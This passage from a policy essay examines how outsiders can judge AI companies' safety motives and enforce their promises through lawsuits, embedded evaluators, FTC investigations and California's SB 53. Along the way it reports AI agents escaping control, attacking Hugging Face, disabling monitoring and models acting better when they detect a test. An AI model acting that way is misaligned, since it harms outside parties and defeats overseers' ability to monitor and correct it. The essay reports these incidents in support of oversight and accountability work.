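These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often each kind of company signs or refuses pledges, but they show why refusing a popular pledge can reveal more than signing it. Signing several pledges also adds little evidence. Five signatures would raise the belief to 64% if each were independent evidence, but a company that signs one pledge for publicity will probably sign the next for the same reason.

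People who reason correctly from the same evidence can still disagree about whether a company is sincere, because they started with different estimates. A sceptic who gives the company a 10% chance of being sincere should raise that to 40% after the demanding act, while someone who started at 50% should raise it to 86%.

A company's motives are harder to infer when it may also want to keep its partners engaged. Suppose a company privately reports an incident to a government agency. A company that wants publicity might do this with probability 0.1, while a sincere company and one that needs the agency's cooperation might each do it with probability 0.6. If all three motives were equally likely at first, the chance that the company is signalling falls to 8% after the report, while the chances of sincerity and partner retention each rise to only 46%.

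### Observations that separate the motives

The most useful evidence comes from actions that a company with purely strategic motives would have little reason to take. One example is being careful when nobody is watching, as when Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. But outsiders know about this only because Anthropic later told them. A company that faced ten such choices and was careful in three could disclose only those three. A company might also behave well in private because it expects leaks.

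Another test is whether a company still takes safety measures after the reward for them ends, as Anthropic did when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards under the Trump administration. But one reward can replace another, so a company may keep a measure it adopted for officials because customers have come to expect it. A sincere company can also fail the test if it drops a safeguard that a rival's release has made nearly useless.

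Unpublicised spending is harder to fake than a speech, but companies decide what counts as safety. For example, a company might spend $10 billion on computing, including $500 million on alignment research and $1.5 billion on product filters and tests that its customers would demand anyway. It could truthfully report that 20% goes to safety, although only the 5% spent on research would be much evidence of its motives. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, an article in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but outsiders can infer little from this unless they know what the companies would have spent otherwise. Lower spending can also mislead, because a safeguard may just have become more efficient, as Anthropic's classifiers did.

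Choices made before an incident, such as the restriction on Mythos Preview, are informative about a company's motives because almost any company will respond after one. But a company usually learns of its own accidents before outsiders do, so a decision that looks farsighted may be a response to an accident it hasn't disclosed.

Even good evidence of a company's motives goes out of date as founders leave, new shareholders arrive and competition gets closer. Suppose an observer is 86% confident that a company is sincere, but each year there is a 20% chance of a change so large that the old evidence no longer applies and confidence should return to 50%. After three years without new evidence, the observer should be only 68% confident. By this reasoning, Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 is weaker evidence of the company's motives in 2026 than it was of its motives at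 the time.

### Documents and testimony from lawsuits

A record of what executives told each other before a decision would be better evidence than anything they said in public afterwards. Lawsuits sometimes reveal such records. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, which reached trial in 2026, Elon Musk accused the company he had co-founded of betraying its non-profit mission. The dispute revealed emails, private notes and sworn testimony going back to OpenAI's first months.

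In a January 2016 email to the other founders, Ilya Sutskever gave a strategic reason for OpenAI's early promise of openness. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". The email is a decade old, though, and concerns openness, which isn't quite the same as safety. OpenAI also published it in 2024 because Musk's agreement with it helped the company's defence.

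In private notes from 2017, Greg Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say the founders were committed to the non-profit, because it would have been a lie if they changed the structure three months later. OpenAI objected that Musk's side had quoted the notes selectively. The notes are strong evidence that Brockman saw the difference between making a commitment and meaning it, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI intended, because people write down thoughts they later reject and he was only one of the founders.

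Sutskever also testified under oath in 2025 about a 52-page memo in which he had accused Sam Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Lying under oath is a crime, so testimony deserves more weight than an interview. But the memo relied heavily on screenshots from one colleague, Mira Murati, and Sutskever had wanted the board to remove Altman. If the accusation is right, outsiders should discount what Altman says about OpenAI's motives, but they still wouldn't know why the company adopted any particular safeguard.

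A newer case may produce evidence that bears directly on safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, and each side in a lawsuit picks the documents that suit it. But if the case goes far enough, a court could force OpenAI to hand over records it would not otherwise publish.

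### Resignations and whistleblowers

Employees are most reliable about what they saw themselves. Jan Leike, for example, knew firsthand that his team at OpenAI had struggled to get computing power, but he was less well placed to know why.

Resigning usually means giving up a well-paid job, so it is good evidence that a person believes what they say, but what they say may have little to do with the company's motives. The Los Angeles Times mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 with a dire warning about the threat AI poses to humanity. Someone could be that frightened of the technology while working for an entirely sincere company.

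The silence of other employees is hard to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI's agreements with staff contained clauses that required silence and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports. Former employees who said nothing may have been satisfied, or they may have been afraid of losing their options. OpenAI's policy now forbids retaliation and recognises the right of staff to report to government agencies, and the company has had an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. But its own legal, compliance, security and employee relations teams handle reports of possible violations, so the company can correct a problem without outsiders hearing of it.

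In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so he knew what they had requested and received. But he and Balesni have an obvious reason to think badly of OpenAI, and the public can't read the messages.

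Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, that fear would make it harder for outsiders to learn anything from the staff who remain.

### Checking conduct instead of motive

Because motives are hard to establish, it may be more practical to check what companies do. A fire inspector doesn't need to know why a factory owner installed sprinklers, as long as they work and someone tests them again next year.

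Companies already invite some outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes reviews of the company's risk assessment methods, and sessions in which specialists try a model on real tasks from their field. Other testers have usually examined a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether the company's own monitoring would catch a model that misbehaved during internal use.

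A model may also detect a test and behave better than usual. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this problem. That limits what an audit can establish about a model, but an auditor can still check whether the company ran the tests it promised. Apollo isn't neutral, since it sells its expertise in this area and wanted to become an embedded evaluator. Still, its argument about timing is sound, because a test of the final model can't detect an attack that has already happened.

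Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, set out a broader plan for checking companies in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, which he wrote before the US election of November 2024. He wanted outsiders to be able to have high confidence in four things:

- the developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, enable someone else to cause one, or let thieves steal a model that could;
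- its statements about risks and safeguards are complete and accurate;
- its statements about how people use its technology are complete and accurate;
- it isn't planning to harm anyone deliberately, and outsiders would see signs of a change in time to act.

Only the last of these is about intentions, and even there Brundage asks for visible warning signs and doesn't expect anyone to know what executives are thinking. But the information needed to prove such claims may also help competitors or thieves. He suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without revealing all the evidence for it. Rivals could also exchange information a little at a time, with each step depending on the one before, or a law could require all companies to disclose the same things, so that none loses by going first.

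Brundage also proposes paying whistleblowers who expose false claims, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards people who report financial fraud. For example, an employee might reveal that a company had shown its auditors a safer model than the one it was using. Suppose 20 people know about a deception like this and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. There is then a 64% chance that at least one will. If a reward raises each person's chance to 15%, the chance of exposure is 96%. A company that expects this may not attempt the deception. But rewards could also tempt people to leak trade secrets or invent violations, as Brundage acknowledges.

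He recommended starting with pilots, inspired by an experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions. Two years later, AI companies began negotiating their own pilots.

### The offers of September 2026

The embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei promised to admit in September 2026 would have "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, with offices, badges and company laptops. They could watch training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic built and used its models. Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI. This access could also help reassure rivals that a company wasn't racing in secret.

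The companies kept the right to choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named Accenture first, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In an open letter published that month, evaluators argued that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the developer. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

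Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said within days that they should have "editorial independence". In private, both companies were asking for much more control, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. Proposals under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

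By 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have softened. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but wasn't asking to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

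Leaked negotiating positions help outsiders judge a company's motives because the public wasn't supposed to see them. Here they suggest that the companies valued secrecy more than their September statements implied. The offers may still have been sincere, since a company that wanted a thorough inspection might also worry about losing research worth billions of dollars.

### How the Hugging Face investigation worked

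METR and Redwood Research had already run into these problems that summer. OpenAI first planned to let their researchers work on site for two days, but the visit grew to six days over three trips. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

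METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments, but said that no other removal mattered to their conclusions. They also admitted that their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a worry that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

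Evaluators also have an incentive to keep their partners engaged. An evaluator that can investigate a company only by invitation has a reason to be gentle, even if nobody asks it to be and the company isn't paying it. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

### OpenAI's first four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a good deal.

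| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
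| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's inner workings | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of what such an agreement contains. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and office space. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also see the report in advance and ask for redactions. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control, and sends the unredacted version to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

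Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives some protection against selective secrecy. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, though it may do so for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

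Critics thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

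In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors. But he noted that none of the four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the biggest omission for anyone trying to judge those commitments. The assessors may find that a model is deceptive or that a test is poor, and still be unable to say whether OpenAI did what it promised.

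The gap between September and November is what one would expect from a company that wanted credit for a generous offer while the attack on Hugging Face was in the news. But a sincere company might have produced the same gap if it made a hasty promise and then listened to its lawyers and security staff. OpenAI's response to later requests for access will be more informative, because the company has already had most of the publicity.

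Little of this work could be finished by the end of 2026. Transluce's six weeks of work were due to start in early December and run into January, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027. Apollo's four months of work would last until mid-March 2027 even if it had started on the day of the announcement. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined.

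## How promises made for strategic reasons can become binding

OpenAI's outside assessors won't check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, but a court or a regulator could. If enforcement is good enough, a company's reasons for making a promise may not matter much, because even a company that signed only for publicity would have to keep it.

The company in the decision rule loses 10 by adopting a measure and values the risk reduction at 4, so it dropped the measure when its partner left. If it now faced a penalty of 20 for dropping the measure and a 30% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty would be 6, just enough to make it keep the measure. A company that doesn't value the risk reduction at all would need a 50% chance of getting caught, while one that values it at 11 would need no enforcement. A company's motive therefore still affects how closely officials have to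 watch it.

Motive matters more when a company's promises don't cover a danger. If the same companies discover one that nobody foresaw, neither faces a penalty for ignoring it. The company that values the risk reduction at 11 will act, and the one that values it at 4 won't. This is a realistic problem in AI. Most pledges emphasised testing before public release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside the company.

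### Deception under federal consumer law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the Commission's 1983 policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, which makes the law useful against promises made for strategic reasons.

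The US Federal Trade Commission has treated broken privacy promises as deception since the late 1990s. It accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled by accepting an order in 2012, then agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of that order. The Commission generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so a company that breaks a promise may face a fine only if it then violates an order.

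If an AI developer advertises that an outside auditor checks every new model, then releases one that nobody has checked, the promise would be fairly easy to enforce, because the claim is specific and business customers may rely on it. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to enforce, as is the Joint Commitment of September 2026, which AI Central notes is phrased in terms of what companies "should" do. Materiality could also be a problem, because someone who pays for a chatbot to help with spreadsheets may never have heard of a pledge to protect model weights, let alone chosen the product because of it.

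The ban on unfair practices covers conduct that causes substantial injury which consumers can't reasonably avoid and which the benefits don't outweigh. It doesn't depend on a promise, so it might apply to a company that never made any safety commitments.

### The Commission's investigation of AI companies

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the investigation began that summer. On 14 October the Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The Commission could use the marketing materials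 to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

On 26 October the Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It sent similar demands to people at other AI companies but wouldn't say whether any of them worked at OpenAI. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported on 4 November that the Commission had announced no action against Anthropic or OpenAI and no date for the testimony. An investigation is not an accusation that anyone broke the law.

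The investigation also includes METR, which had helped both companies analyse their incidents. Officials may need its records, but independent researchers could become less willing to examine accidents if doing so gets them investigated by the federal government.

The Cato Institute welcomed the idea that the Commission could punish companies for breaking the Joint Commitment, but warned that officials could abuse this power because it lacks clear limits. Nobody has said, for instance, whether a company that passes its audit would be safe from legal action. Officials could enforce vague promises strictly against a company they dislike and overlook the same conduct at a friendlier one. Companies would then have a reason to please officials as well as keep their promises.

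### Lawsuits by the states

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, and they have moved faster than the Commission. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. These cases mostly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children.

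California's lawsuit of 16 November has more to do with the commitments frontier developers make about testing. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It claims that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies.

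If California proves that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards, the company couldn't defend itself by showing that its assurances were sincere, because the state's unfair competition law doesn't require an intent to deceive. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it doesn't rebut the claim about OpenAI's safeguards.

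California is seeking $2,500 for each violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). The total would be $200,000 if a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in which OpenAI is said to have lost control of its agents as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it instead counted each person misled by a false assurance and there were a million of them. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state also wants changes to OpenAI's practices and any profits from the allegedly risky conduct. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the fines.

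### Statements to investors

Investors can sue a company that misled them about safety. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, they have to show that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important;
- it knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it;
- they relied on the statement when they bought or sold shares;
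- they lost money because of it.

Motive can matter here, because a company that sincerely planned to keep a promise and later changed its mind hasn't necessarily committed fraud. A company faces more legal risk if its emails show that it never intended to keep the promise, or if it kept advertising a safeguard after switching it off.

The rule covers private share sales too, so OpenAI has to be careful even before it lists. Anthropic faces a stricter standard for the registration statement it made public in October 2026 for its planned share sale. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can recover losses caused by an important false statement in that document without proving that the company knew it was false.

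Investors have also sued under these laws over physical safety. In 2010, an explosion killed 29 people at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Shareholders sued, arguing that Massey had misled them about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. A safety promise can therefore become expensive even when it was meant to protect people other than those who sue.

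But courts usually dismiss claims based on vague boasts. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as writing that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". An investor would struggle to prove that sentence false. Securities law also requires a company to be honest about danger but not to reduce it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the Commission's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. That warning helps protect Anthropic from investors' claims, whether or not its models become safer.

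### Laws that make companies follow their frameworks

California's SB 53 makes following a safety framework a legal duty, and New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
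| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

In California, a large developer must also publish its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

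Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, so officials depend heavily on what companies and whistleblowers tell them. Illinois's SB 315 does provide for safety audits. All three laws could be vulnerable to federal action. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 intended to discourage state regulation of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53.

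The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards against deception and sabotage that its framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it judged that the model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

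OpenAI may always have intended the narrower reading, but it explained this in the safety report released with the model, when that reading was convenient. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating. When California sued in November, it cited its unfair competition and nuisance laws on the complaint's first page, not SB 53. The general laws may be easier to use because the state doesn't have to win an argument about what a company's framework means.

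The penalties are also small for companies of this size. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that. A company that would lose $20 million by delaying a model for extra tests would save money by breaking its promise, even if it were certain to pay the fine. The fine is a stronger deterrent if it comes with a court order, bad publicity or a lawsuit from investors.

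A company can also avoid a violation by changing the promise. Under SB 53, it must publish any significant change and its justification within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law as asking companies to adopt a voluntary plan "of your choice" and communicate honestly about it. That is a low standard, but it makes it harder to abandon a promise without telling anyone.

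### How a public justification constrains a company

A promise can also bind a company without any law. In *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998), the political theorist Jon Elster observed that people speaking publicly in constitutional assemblies usually have to defend their proposals as good for everyone, even when their reasons are selfish. This changes what they can ask for, an effect he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

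Elster identified two reasons for this. If a principle matches a speaker's interests perfectly, listeners will suspect that the speaker made it up to suit themselves, so the speaker has to accept some arrangement that is partly against their interests. And a speaker who has used a principle will look opportunistic if they drop it when it stops helping them.

AI companies face pressure both to accept rules that constrain them and to keep their promises. A developer that asks for safety rules looks more credible if some of those rules would also slow it down. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the bill's sponsor could hold the company to its own promises without knowing whether those promises were sincere.

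Staff can press a company to keep its promises more effectively than most critics can. A company that recruits people by talking about safety will employ many who believe what it said, and they can object, refuse work or leave. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power damaged OpenAI partly because the company had publicly promised computing power to research like his. Customers can also write the promises into contracts, which they can enforce in court.

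But the fear of looking hypocritical constrains a company only while its audience remembers the promise and cares about it. Apple's low score on the White House commitments doesn't seem to have hurt it. A company can also drop a promise and give a new public justification, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge.

### Whether liability weakens promises

If companies can be punished for breaking promises but not for declining to make them, their lawyers will recommend promising less. Suppose a company is 90% sure it can finish a new safeguard by June, and missing a published deadline would cost it $50 million in fines and lawsuits. Publishing the date then has an expected cost of $5 million, while writing that it "aims to" finish the safeguard costs almost nothing. Sincere companies face the same incentive, because even those that try hard to meet their goals will sometimes fail.

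Some evidence since SB 53 passed fits this concern. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a separate document to meet their legal obligations, while keeping a main policy that goes further in some respects. They could be trying to keep the more ambitious promises out of the state's reach, though they may just have wanted a document that follows the law's list of topics. The separation wouldn't protect them completely, because false statements in a voluntary policy can still be deceptive.

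Other evidence suggests that liability isn't the main cause of weaker promises. OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals in April 2025 and xAI removed the specific thresholds from its framework that August, both before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The ambiguous wording in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also predated the law. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the rewrite had been under discussion for a year. Competition explains these changes at least as well as liability does.

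Liability may have a greater effect on what companies disclose. In its lawsuit, California used OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and a research paper in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state can reasonably use such admissions, but other companies may decide it is safer not to publish them. California also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

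Mandatory reporting reduces this problem by making it illegal for a company not to report a serious incident. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents that developers disclose to it, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. The office will combine the disclosures and remove the companies' names, so the public will learn more about how often incidents occur but not which developers broke their promises.
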